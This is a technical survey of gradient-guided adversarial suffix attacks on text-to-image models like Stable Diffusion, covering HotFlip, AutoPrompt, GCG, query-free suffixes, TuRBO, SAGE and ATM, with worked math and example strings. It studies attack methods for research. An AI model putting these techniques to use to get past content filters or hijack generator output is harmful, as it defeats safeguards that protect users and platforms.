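# Gradient-guided adversarial suffix search against text-to-image diffusion models

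## How a prompt steers an image, and what an adversarial suffix is

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens that, when appended to a prompt, makes an image generator draw something other than what the prompt describes. A token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, and a suffix of five or so tokens usually looks like nonsense. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "2 ': embarrassing robot thankfully", which is meant to replace the human with a robot when added to the prompt "a human dancing in the rain". This suffix contains the target word "robot", and the paper reports that suffixes often contain the target word.

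A program searches for these strings automatically. The gradient-guided version uses derivatives of the generator's text-processing network to estimate which tokens are worth trying. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and target early versions (1.4 to 2.1) of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image generators.

### From six words to a picture

Stable Diffusion first splits the prompt into tokens, which a network called the text encoder turns into the vectors that condition the image. In the early versions, this encoder is the text half of a CLIP model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text networks together to match pictures with captions, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 lower-case entries, so the vocabulary size V is about 50,000.

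The prompt "A human dancing in the rain" takes six tokens, one per word. The tokeniser adds a start token and an end token, then pads the sequence to 77 positions. (The CLIP paper gives the maximum as 76, but work on Stable Diffusion uses 77.) The start token is at position 0, the words are at positions 1 to 6, the end token is at position 7, and padding fills the other 69 positions. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the padding consists of repeated end tokens. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) found that this detail matters more than it should.

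Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the encoder looks up a vector for that number. It adds a vector for the token's position, then passes the vectors for all positions through a stack of transformer layers, which combine information from different positions. The output is 77 vectors, called hidden states, typically with 768 numbers each. A vector that represents something in this way is called an embedding, and the text embedding of a prompt is all 77 hidden states together, or 59,136 numbers.

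An attacker needs a way to tell whether two embeddings are alike, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the human prompt at (1, 0) and the robot prompt at (0, 1), and that adding a suffix to the human prompt moved its embedding to (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so its similarity to the human prompt is 3/5 = 0.6, down from 1, and its similarity to the robot prompt is 4/5 = 0.8, up from 0. The embedding is now closer in direction to the robot prompt than to the human prompt. Length doesn't affect the result, so (6, 8) has the same similarities. Real prompts that differ by one noun start out much closer together than these,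 but the calculation is the same in 59,136 dimensions.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with the same measure, using 400 million image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768. They adjusted both networks to raise the cosine similarity of each true pair and lower that of every mismatched pair in a batch. They represented each caption by the hidden state at its end token, so training directly optimised only that position, while Stable Diffusion uses all 77.

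*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, the design that generates the picture. An autoencoder compresses images into a much smaller grid, the latent, and its decoder turns latents back into pixels. For a 512 × 512 picture in Stable Diffusion 1, the latent is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell. Generation starts with a latent of random noise. A network called a U-Net estimates the noise, and the sampler removes some of it. These two steps repeat, typically a few dozen times, and then the decoder turns the resulting latent into the final image.

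Text enters at every one of those steps through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q holds a query vector for each place in the latent, K and V hold a key and a value for each of the 77 hidden states (V is a matrix here, not the vocabulary size), and d is the length of a query. The layer compares each query with all 77 keys, the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and each place receives the weighted average of the values. A region that is turning into a figure might put a lot of weight on "human", and a background region might put it on "rain". The prompt affects the image only through the hidden states, which are computed before the U-Net first runs and stay the same at every denoising step.

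### What a suffix can and cannot change

Radford and colleagues gave CLIP's text encoder masked self-attention, also called a causal mask. With this mask, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens at that position and before it. They used it to keep the option of starting from a pre-trained language model or adding language modelling as a second training task, not for image generation. The text encoder that Rombach and colleagues trained for their own system had no causal mask.

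For an attacker the consequence is exact. Append five tokens to the dancing human and they occupy positions 7 to 11, which pushes the end token to position 12. The hidden states at positions 0 to 6, including the one for "human", are the same as before. Only the 70 states from position 7 onwards can differ. These include the padding, because CLIP has no padding mask of the kind language models use to keep filler positions empty of meaning, as Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out. (Newer generators such as FLUX rely on a different encoder, T5, which has no causal mask.)

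The suffix cannot change the hidden state of "human", the word it is meant to override, but it can reduce the attention that word receives. The attention weights at each place in the latent must sum to one, so if the suffix creates keys that match a query better, "human" loses weight. The positions after the prompt also carry a lot of information.

The end token is the clearest case. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, generated images for "a man riding a bicycle" from a single end token's hidden state and got pictures similar to those from the full prompt. *Follow the Flow* (2025) examined SDXL-Turbo, a later model that also uses CLIP, and found that images made from the end token often contained nearly everything in the prompt.

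The evidence on padding is less clear. Kim and No tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a training picture almost exactly. When they replaced the end token and padding with zeros and kept only the words, the image's similarity to the original was just 0.04 on a copy-detection score. When they zeroed the words and kept the rest, the score was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that they treat as little visible difference. Memorised prompts are unusual, though. Yu and colleagues ran similar tests on ordinary prompts in the same model, but published few cases. Blanking the words of "A photo of dog" still gave a dog. The dog disappeared when they also blanked the first few padding positions, but not when they blanked most of the later padding. They also found that the words mattered more than an equal number of padding positions, which is unexpected given Kim and No's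 results.

*Padding Tone* (2025) seems to contradict both. Across 500 prompts with ten random seeds each, replacing a prompt's padding with neutral padding barely changed the images from Stable Diffusion 2, and the study concludes that models with frozen text encoders ignore padding. But none of the six models it tested was a Stable Diffusion 1 release. Kim and No plausibly suggest that the results differ because version 2.1 no longer repeats the end token in the padding positions, so it lacks the dozens of near-copies that give padding its influence in 1.4. The safest assumption is that a suffix works through its own positions and the end token in all of these models, and also through the padding in the oldest ones.

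The causal mask also makes the attack harder, because information about early words spreads to every later position. In "a cat and a dog", information about the cat gets mixed into the hidden state for "dog". *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) uses this to explain why generators muddle the two animals. In the running example, "human" comes before the suffix and the end token, so information about it can reach all of those positions. The suffix can't delete the original word, so it has to outweigh that word's influence.

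### Why nobody can try every suffix

The source prompt is the prompt under attack, and the target prompt describes the image the attacker wants. Here the target prompt is "a robot dancing in the rain". The attacker picks a suffix length m and a score function whose value rises as the encoder's output for the source prompt plus suffix gets closer to its output for the target prompt. The attacker then searches for the m tokens that give the highest score.

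Each position can hold any of V tokens, so there are V^m possible suffixes. For m = 1 that is about 50,000, and a computer can simply try them all. Every further token multiplies the number by 50,000, and for m = 5:

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

Trying every suffix at a rate of a million per second would take about ten billion years. (Shahgir and colleagues round the number of suffixes up to 10²⁴, and their general formula swaps the base and exponent.) The attacker also cannot safely choose the token at each position independently, because tokens interact inside the encoder and the best choice at one position depends on the tokens at the others. A practical search can test only a tiny fraction of the suffixes, so it needs some guidance about which ones to try, which gradients can provide.

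### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the image stops matching the source prompt, whatever appears instead. Concept removal is narrower and aims to remove one element, such as the young man in "a snake and a young man". An entity swap aims to replace one object with another and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. For example, a figure dancing in the rain would become a robot dancing in the rain.

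A swap is harder than the other two. Shahgir and colleagues tried suffixes made only of tokens for single ASCII characters, the letters and symbols on a basic keyboard. These suffixes could remove "on a flower" from "a bee sitting on a flower", but they could not move the bee to a leaf. Shahgir and colleagues suspect that such tokens can disturb CLIP's embedding but cannot add new information to it. The standard for a successful swap is also stricter. When they tried to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin, some images showed both, and they counted those as failures.

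Much of the literature on prompt attacks is about getting past content filters. Harmless swaps are better for studying the mechanism, because every swap can be tried in both directions. An experimenter can try to turn the human into a robot and the robot into a human, then compare the results.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can compute derivatives through any part of it. A grey-box attacker knows only the text encoder. A black-box attacker can only submit prompts and look at the resulting images. *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech* (Shahariar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts attacks by method, into gradient-based ones and those that rely on queries or heuristics. This grouping does not match the one by access, because a genetic algorithm that calls the text encoder uses no gradients but still requires access to the encoder.

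Grey-box access is a realistic assumption for early Stable Diffusion, since version 1.4 uses a CLIP encoder whose weights OpenAI published, and version 2.1 uses an openly available counterpart called OpenCLIP. Shahgir and colleagues had access to the whole generator, but their search uses only the encoder.

The search scores prompts using the text encoder rather than finished images, mostly to save computation. Shahariar and colleagues, who used the same kind of search, tested 512 new prompts at each of 100 steps, or 51,200 prompts per run. Their image settings call for 50 denoising steps per picture, so drawing even one picture per prompt would have taken more than two and a half million denoising steps per run. One picture would not have been enough either, because the image depends on random starting noise, and a good suffix could score badly by chance. The encoder needs only one pass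 per prompt and always gives the same prompt the same score. Derivatives are also computed back through the encoder alone, without 50 rounds of the U-Net. Shahariar and colleagues took about eight minutes to attack one pair of prompts on one graphics card.

The attacker gives up certainty about the picture, because a high score means only that the encoder's output has moved towards the target prompt. The U-Net may still draw a human. Shahariar and colleagues therefore tested each finished suffix by generating seven images, and counted it as a success only if at least four matched the target.

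## 2017 to mid-2023: using gradients to rank token substitutions

Changing one token at a time reduces the options from 3 × 10²³ possible suffixes to about 246,000 substitutions per step (five positions times 49,152 tokens), which is still too many to test. At the speed of Shahariar and colleagues' attack, testing them all would take about 38 minutes per step, or more than two and a half days for 100 steps.

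Gradients give a rough estimate of the effect of all 246,000 token substitutions from one forward and one backward pass through the network. The search can then test only the most promising ones exactly. Researchers developed this method on text classifiers and language models between 2017 and mid-2023. It also applies to CLIP because CLIP's text encoder, like those models, starts by looking up a vector for each token.

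### Estimating the effect of a new token

Let E be the encoder's table of token embeddings, with one row per token, so that E_a is the row for token a. Suppose token a sits at one position of the suffix and all the other tokens stay as they are. The loss then depends only on the vector at that position. Its gradient g gives the slope of the loss in every direction around E_a. Replacing a with another token v moves the vector from E_a to E_v, which changes the loss by roughly

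L(v) − L(a) ≈ (E_v − E_a) · g

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, or linearisation, so it ignores any curvature in the loss between the two embeddings. The vector that CLIP adds for the token's position is the same before and after the swap, so it cancels. A negative result predicts a lower loss. If g is instead the gradient of the score function, a positive result predicts a higher score.

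Programs often compute the same numbers through one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector x has V entries, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying x by the table E picks out one row, so it gives the same embedding as a lookup. The lookup has no derivative but the multiplication does, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026). By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to x is

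∂L/∂x = E g

This is the one-hot gradient, and its entry for token v is E_v · g. Replacing token a with token v moves the 1 in the one-hot vector from entry a to entry v. The estimated change is therefore the gradient's entry for v minus its entry for a, or E_v · g − E_a · g, which is the formula above.

The term E_a · g is the same for every candidate at a given position, so a search can omit it when ranking tokens at that position, but not when comparing swaps at different positions.

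One backward pass gives g at every position, and each position then needs V dot products. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) report in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that these dot products took less computation than a forward pass for all their models.

### HotFlip and the top estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one example, changing the "d" in "mood" to a capital "P" in a news story about Soweto's hundredth birthday moved the classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Their loss measured the classifier's error on the correct label, so they looked for the swap with the largest estimated increase in loss.

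Attacks with several changes used beam search, which keeps a handful of partly changed texts and extends each of them. After every change, the search recomputed the gradient on the new text, then added the next estimate to the running total. With a beam of ten, the classifier misclassified more than 90% of the test stories with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search, which keeps only one text, did worse.

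HotFlip ranks swaps by their estimated effect on the loss and doesn't compute their true loss before choosing. This saves a lot of computation, but a bad estimate can send the search to the wrong token.

### When the top estimate is the worst choice

As a small example of how badly this can go, suppose each embedding has two numbers and the score is the cosine similarity between a token's embedding and a target t = (0.6, 0.8), with no encoder in between. The current token's embedding is (1, 0), so its score is 0.6.

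For a target of length 1, the gradient of cosine similarity at an embedding e is

g = (t − cos(e, t) · e/|e|) / |e|

At (1, 0) this gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). The first number is zero because a small move along the first axis only changes the embedding's length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity.

Now take candidate A, with the embedding (0, 2). The step from the current token is (−1, 2), and its dot product with (0, 0.8) is 1.6. The true score of A is (0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.8, so the true gain is only 0.2. The same calculation for two more candidates gives:

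| Candidate | Embedding | Distance from current token | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | 2.24 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| B | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.4 | about 0.29 |

The prediction for A is impossible because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the score can rise by at most 0.4. A search that takes the top estimate (k = 1) picks A, the worst of the three. With k = 2, the search computes the exact scores of A and B and picks B, which points straight at the target. It makes sense to use the gradient to choose which tokens to test and the exact score to choose which one to keep. This takes k extra forward passes.

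### From AutoPrompt to GCG

By 2019, Wallace and colleagues had already added exact loss calculations to the HotFlip estimate. They used the estimate to shortlist the top-k tokens at each position, worked through the positions from left to right, and compared the resulting sequences by their actual loss.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) turned this into a simpler loop. They wanted to find out what language models learn in training, so they searched for tokens that would make a model give correct answers. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position, shortlists the k tokens with the highest values of E_v · g (where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer), tests all k exactly, and keeps the best one for the next step. Estimating takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so with k = 100, one of the values they tried, the tests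 account for nearly all of the computation.

The language model RoBERTa was best at judging whether a film review was positive when the template put the odd string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. It reached 91.4% accuracy on the test set with this template, compared with 85.2% with one Shin and colleagues wrote by hand.

The greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, spreads its tests over all positions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Each step works like this:

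1. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the one-hot gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
3. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Compute the exact loss of all B copies and keep the copy with the lowest loss.

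The search repeats this T times. With five positions and k = 100, for example, step 2 reduces about 246,000 possible swaps to 500. Step 3 samples from those 500 regardless of rank, so the 100th-ranked token for a position is as likely to be tested as the top-ranked one.

Zou and colleagues found that GCG did substantially better than AutoPrompt on language models with the same number of exact tests per step, though the change between the methods looks minor. A likely reason is that some positions already hold good tokens. AutoPrompt wastes a whole step when it picks one of these positions, while GCG tests swaps at other positions in the same step.

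GCG as published keeps the best of the B copies even if that copy is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This can help the search escape a local minimum, but a program should also store the best suffix found so far.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The error in the worked example grows with distance, from about 0.1 for C to 0.56 for B and 1.4 for A. This is expected of a Taylor approximation, which is most accurate close to the point where the search took the gradient. But token embeddings are separate points, so a search can't move only part of the way towards a token.

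In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) say that AutoPrompt and GCG need many exact tests because of this problem. Their program looks for "glitch tokens", which a language model cannot repeat when asked to. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current token's, then tests the top eight.

Staying close makes the estimates more trustworthy, but it also rules out good tokens that are further away. In the worked example, a search restricted to the nearest token would end up with C and miss B. Wu and colleagues' program found about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier detector with the same number of checks. However, none of the detectors they compared it with use gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close or settle whether the restriction is worthwhile.

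Long embeddings cause a related error. If A is halved in length, from (0, 2) to (0, 1), its true gain is still 0.2, because cosine similarity does not depend on length. But its predicted gain falls from 1.6 to 0.8, which puts it below B. A had the top estimate only because its embedding was long. In a real encoder, length can affect the true gain, because the token's vector passes through many layers before the search measures cosine similarity. But for a fixed direction, the estimate still grows in proportion to length, while the true effect may not.

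Changing several tokens at once introduces another error, because the linear estimate adds up the predictions for the separate swaps. Suppose the score depends on the sum of two token embeddings, which is currently (3, 0), and that a swap at either position would add (0, 4). The target is still (0.6, 0.8). Either swap alone gives (3, 4) and a perfect score of 1. Both together give (3, 8) and a score of about 0.96. The linear estimate predicts that making both swaps will gain twice as much as making one, but it gains less than making one.

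AutoPrompt and GCG avoid this by changing one token per step and then recomputing the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied many changes at once, but only to produce training examples quickly. When they trained a classifier on these examples, the full beam-search attack still succeeded 69% of the time, down from 98%. They attribute much of the classifier's remaining weakness to training on a weaker attack than the one used in testing. The two attacks also differ in their use of a beam, so this result doesn't show how much the simultaneous changes weakened the faster attack.

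### How good the shortlist is in practice

Cardoso and colleagues measured the noise directly in a search for text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For 50 features, they revisited saved GCG runs, sampled new swaps from the top 1,024 tokens at each point, and recorded which ones helped.

Swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the shortlist's 1,024 ranks, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. When Cardoso and colleagues instead sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among tokens that the gradient ranked highly. The gradient is therefore somewhat useful for narrowing down the vocabulary, but it orders the shortlist poorly, except that the best swaps tend to be near the top. Its errors were also systematic, since most of the tokens that lowered the loss despite very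 poor estimates were punctuation and formatting tokens.

This raises the question of how much a search needs the gradient. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four language models, with the same limit on computation for each method. It ranked them by the lowest loss each reached, so a lower average rank is better. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, which fits the worked example. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, while PAL, a variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3.

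RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, had an average rank of about 5, roughly level with GCG. A search that picks candidates at random but tests them exactly can therefore perform about as well as the standard gradient-guided method. The gradient still helps, since PAL beat RAL by about two ranks, more than the 1.48 needed for statistical significance. But most of the gain over HotFlip seems to come from exact testing. The ranking was much the same on four text-embedding models, which are closer to CLIP's text encoder than a chatbot is. The benchmark did not cover attacks on image generators.

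### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

If the shortlist can be rough, an approximate gradient that takes less compute might be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues tried this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) by removing the backward pass. They ran GCG on a set of training prompts, saved the network's hidden states and the true gradients, and fitted a linear regression to predict the gradient from a hidden state in one of the network's middle layers. During a new attack, the search uses the predicted gradient to produce the shortlist, then still computes each candidate's exact loss before choosing.

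They tested this token search on three language models with two sets of prompts. It got through about 1.5 to 3 times as many attacks per second as ordinary GCG. Where either method succeeded at all, the new version produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. Success rates were similar. On Qwen2.5-3B they were 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones for the first set of prompts, and 69% and 60% for the second. On Llama-2-7B they were 19.4% and 17.2%, then 21% for both. Qwen3-4B resisted both versions, with success rates of 5% or less. The confidence intervals overlapped throughout, so the higher figures don't show that predicted gradients are better. (The paper's headline figure, a 532% increase in speed, is for a different attack that alters the embeddings directly and doesn't have to find real tokens.)

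Ciosek and colleagues also tried completely random suffixes, which did much worse. But they chose those suffixes without testing any alternatives, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the predicted gradient from the benefit of exact testing. A fairer baseline would draw random candidates and test them exactly, as RAL does. RAL did well in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, so some of the success with predicted gradients may come from exact testing rather than the predictions.

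The method also requires work up front, because a new model, objective or type of prompt may need a new regression. It would probably save little computation in attacks on image generators. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, and Shahariar and colleagues ran 512 forward passes per step to test candidates. Removing the backward pass from a search like theirs would save less than 1% of the computation. Testing fewer candidates would save far more, but the quality of the shortlist would then matter more.

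## 2022 to 2023: the first automated prompt attacks on image generators

The first adversarial prompts for image generators were written by hand. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) joined pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds" to make "uccoisegeljaros", and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 drew birds from that word alone. This probably worked because the tokeniser splits an unknown word into smaller pieces, which the model had learned to associate with images from captions in several languages. The made-up words didn't always work on other models. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL·E 2 but mushrooms in DALL·E mini, an unrelated model, while "maripofarterling" produced butterflies in both.

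Changing the image with these words was easier than with a suffix, because the prompt usually contained no other noun to override. Making them also required a person with some knowledge of languages. To automate the search, a program needs a score for how well each prompt works. Four groups proposed such scores in the first half of 2023. One computed its score from the text encoder's output, and the other three used generated images.

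### Five characters and no images

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, attacked version 1.4 by adding a "word" of five characters to the end of a prompt. The search needs only grey-box access and never runs the image generator, which is why they called the attack query-free. If x is the source prompt, x′ is the same prompt with the five characters added, and enc is the text encoder, the search looks for the x′ that gives the lowest value of

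cos(enc(x), enc(x′))

This objective pushes the embedding away from the source prompt but doesn't specify where it should go, so the basic attack is untargeted. Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of searching:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats each position as a choice from a set of candidate tokens and uses gradients to make the choice. They ran it for 100 steps.
- Greedy search picks the five characters that lower the similarity most.
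- A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate strings, computes the exact similarity for each one, and creates new candidates by operations such as random mutation. They ran it for 50 generations with 20 candidates in each.

They measured the results with the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a text and an image. A lower score means a more effective attack. Each figure below is an average over 20 prompts with ten images each. The first row compares the images with the original prompt, and the second compares them with the name of an object the attack tried to remove.

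| Attack | No suffix | Random characters | Greedy | PGD | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Removing one object | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Random characters barely changed the score, so the effect comes from the search and not just from adding nonsense to the end of the prompt. The genetic algorithm, which uses no gradients, did best, although its lead over PGD almost disappears in the second row. It also used more computation, since its 50 generations took about 1,000 encoder passes, while 100 PGD steps take the equivalent of roughly 300. Gradient-free searches are still used, and *CAHS-Attack* (2025) is a black-box example guided by CLIP.

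Zhuang and colleagues didn't report an attack success rate, and it's hard to tell from a CLIP score alone whether an object has disappeared from the image. In one example, they added a five-character string beginning with "E" to the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall", and the pictures changed to something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*. The score fell by 0.076, from 0.293 to 0.217. The genetic algorithm lowered the score by 0.074 on average, so by this measure a typical attack had about as large an effect as one that replaced the bicycle altogether.

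The four characters added alongside "E" mattered a great deal to the result, even though they have no obvious meaning. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the robot appeared because the model read "wall" and "E" together. Adding only "E" gave a score of 0.297 and adding "WALLE" gave 0.291, and neither changed the picture much. Replacing "wall" with "wall-E" sometimes produced a robot, but the score was still 0.285. The search was set up only to move away from the bicycle prompt, not to produce a robot.

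### Removing one object

To remove a chosen object, Zhuang and colleagues restricted the same objective to the parts of the embedding that seemed to represent that object. For the young man in "A snake and a young man", the procedure was:

1. Ask ChatGPT for ten simple scenes that end with "and a young man", such as "A bird flew high in the sky and a young man".
2. Delete "and a young man" from each scene, and encode both versions.
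3. For each pair, subtract the embedding without the man from the embedding with him.
4. Keep only the dimensions in which the difference has a consistent sign across the pairs.
5. Search for five characters that minimise the cosine similarity over those dimensions alone.

For step 4, let d_ij be the difference for pair i in dimension j. With n pairs and a threshold ε, the method keeps dimension j if

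|Σᵢ sign(d_ij)| > εn

Zhuang and colleagues used n = 10 and ε = 0.9, so the sum had to exceed 9, which required all ten pairs to agree. If a number rises in nine pairs and falls in one, the sum is 9 − 1 = 8, and the method drops that dimension.

In the paper's examples, the bicycle disappeared while the brick wall stayed, and a plate disappeared from under an apple. But nothing in the objective preserves the wall or the apple, because the method ignores the other dimensions and the search can change them. The scores in the second row of the table measure only how well the images match the removed object, so the evidence that the rest of the scene survives comes from the sample images.

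### Searching with generated images

In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) used a black-box attack, which requires less access to the model, and pursued the more ambitious goal of producing a chosen object. In one example, they put "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" in front of "a picture of the ocean", and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew aircraft. None of the four added tokens produced an aircraft by itself.

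The search represents the four tokens as 3,072 continuous numbers (768 per token). To test a point in this space, it replaces each token's vector with the nearest permitted token, generates five images from the resulting prompt, and gives them to an image classifier. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class. The optimiser, TuRBO, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next points to test.

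Maus and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the target was the classifier's top choice for most of the five images. They also banned tokens that could produce the target on their own. Under these rules, TuRBO succeeded in 25.0% of attempts with specific targets, such as "goldfinch", and 37.3% with broader ones, such as "bird". A simpler search method never succeeded. These rates probably overstate TuRBO's success, because the researchers chose targets that the search had already produced in an easier test.

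They also put their tokens before the prompt, where the tokens can change the hidden state of "ocean". A suffix can't do this because CLIP's causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. The same search might therefore do worse with a suffix.

In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) used white-box access to look for ordinary English prompts that image generators get wrong. Their system, SAGE, starts with a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" and uses a language model to suggest at least 100 possible next words. It then optimises a continuous embedding for the next position, using gradients passed from image classifiers back through the generator. An extra loss term pulls this embedding towards one of the suggested words. SAGE then adds the closest word to the prompt and repeats the process, for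 up to ten words.

SAGE found the prompt "A photo of a cat fighting fish". In Stable Diffusion 2.1, 97% of the resulting images had no cat, apparently because the model treated "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. Human judges confirmed that 59.8% of SAGE's searches for such prompts succeeded on this model, compared with 6.4% for a search that tried the language model's suggestions directly. A prompt counted as a success if only slightly more than 10% of its images were wrong, but the average among successful prompts was 67.5%.

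SAGE can also make a chosen object appear. Liu and colleagues used it to find a single vector that turned "A photo of a cat" into pictures of a car every time. The vector doesn't match any token in the vocabulary, so nobody can type it into a prompt.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, also used white-box access. Their method, Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), replaces or adds words while leaving the name of the main object in place. It learns a number ωᵢ for every token i at each position it can change. It then adds random noise gᵢ and turns the results into weights:

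wᵢ = exp((ωᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((ωⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

This function is called the Gumbel-Softmax. A weighted mixture of token embeddings fills that position in the prompt, so gradients can adjust ω smoothly. The temperature τ controls how close the mixture is to a single token. With only two tokens, whose values of ω + g are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the weights form an almost one-hot vector.

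ATM's loss falls as a CLIP-based image classifier becomes less confident in the correct class and more confident in the highest-scoring wrong class. Two other loss terms keep the new prompt fluent and similar in meaning to the original. After 100 training steps, the program samples 100 prompts from the learned distribution and keeps those whose images the classifier misclassifies.

Du and colleagues tested their gradient search on 1,000 object classes and reported success rates of 91.1% for short prompts and 81.2% for long ones. Random word changes succeeded 79.2% of the time on short prompts and 41.4% on long ones. Most of the success on short prompts therefore doesn't depend on the gradient search, while on long prompts the search roughly doubles the rate. When they increased the number of search steps from 100 to 150, the rate on long prompts fell to 67.2%, which they attribute to overfitting.

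Some of ATM's changes to prompts are easy to understand. For example, changing "a photo of a bat" to "a photo of a bat and a ball" replaces the animal with a baseball bat. The attacker can't choose what appears, because ATM optimizes for any wrong class rather than a specific one.

### Measuring the picture or saving the computation

The four methods differ most in how much work they do to score their prompts:

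| Method | Access | Source of the score | Work per attack | Attacker chooses the new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues (genetic) | Grey-box | Text embeddings | About 1,000 encoder passes | No |
| Maus and colleagues | Black-box | Image classifier | Up to 50,000 images | Yes |
| SAGE, text prompts | White-box | Several image classifiers | Up to 1,000 gradient steps through the generator | No |
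| ATM | White-box | CLIP-based image classifier | About 200 images | No |

The figure for Maus and colleagues is 50,000 images, which is their limit of 10,000 prompts multiplied by five images per prompt. They say a run took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics card, which is hard to reconcile with that many images, even allowing for their rule of stopping a run after 3,000 prompts without progress. ATM needs far fewer images, but it must compute gradients through the generator for half of them.

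An image-space objective measures something much closer to what the attacker wants than a text-space objective does. If the image still contains a cat, a good classifier will detect it, whatever has happened to the text embedding. A text-space objective can miss a successful attack completely. When Liu and colleagues added their vector to the cat prompt, the generator always drew a car, yet the modified prompt's CLIP similarity was 0.742 to the original prompt and only 0.546 to "A photo of a car". This is an extreme case, because the search could use any vector and not just those of real tokens, but it shows that the text embedding can be a poor guide to the picture.

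A search guided by image classifiers will also exploit their mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring images did contain the object, but in a form the classifiers failed to recognise. Adding a classifier trained on outlines, which relies on shape instead of texture, raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5% to 77.5% in a test with 40 runs. ATM used the same CLIP-based classifier to guide the search and to judge success, so its 91.1% success rate may include pictures in which a person would still see the original object.

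For an attacker with a limited budget, it still seems better to start with the text-space objective. Checking the finished suffix on a few generated images, as Shahariar and colleagues did, catches a suffix that scores well with the text encoder but doesn't produce the intended images. It can't recover a good suffix that the text score has already ruled out.

### What was missing by mid-2023

Liu and colleagues note that writing "car" after "A photo of a cat" will often produce a picture with both. An entity swap also has to remove the original object, and none of the four methods offered a way to make one with real tokens and little compute. Zhuang and colleagues could remove an object with little compute but couldn't choose a replacement. Maus and colleagues could choose one, but only by generating thousands of images, and their loss didn't directly penalise leaving the original object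 in the picture. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe much the same gap in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, though they were arguing for their own method, which uses image embeddings as targets.

Methods from language research didn't transfer easily to image generators. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) avoided swapping words for synonyms because a synonym can have a second meaning, which the generator may draw instead. It concluded that word-level and sentence-level attacks "still have a long way to go".

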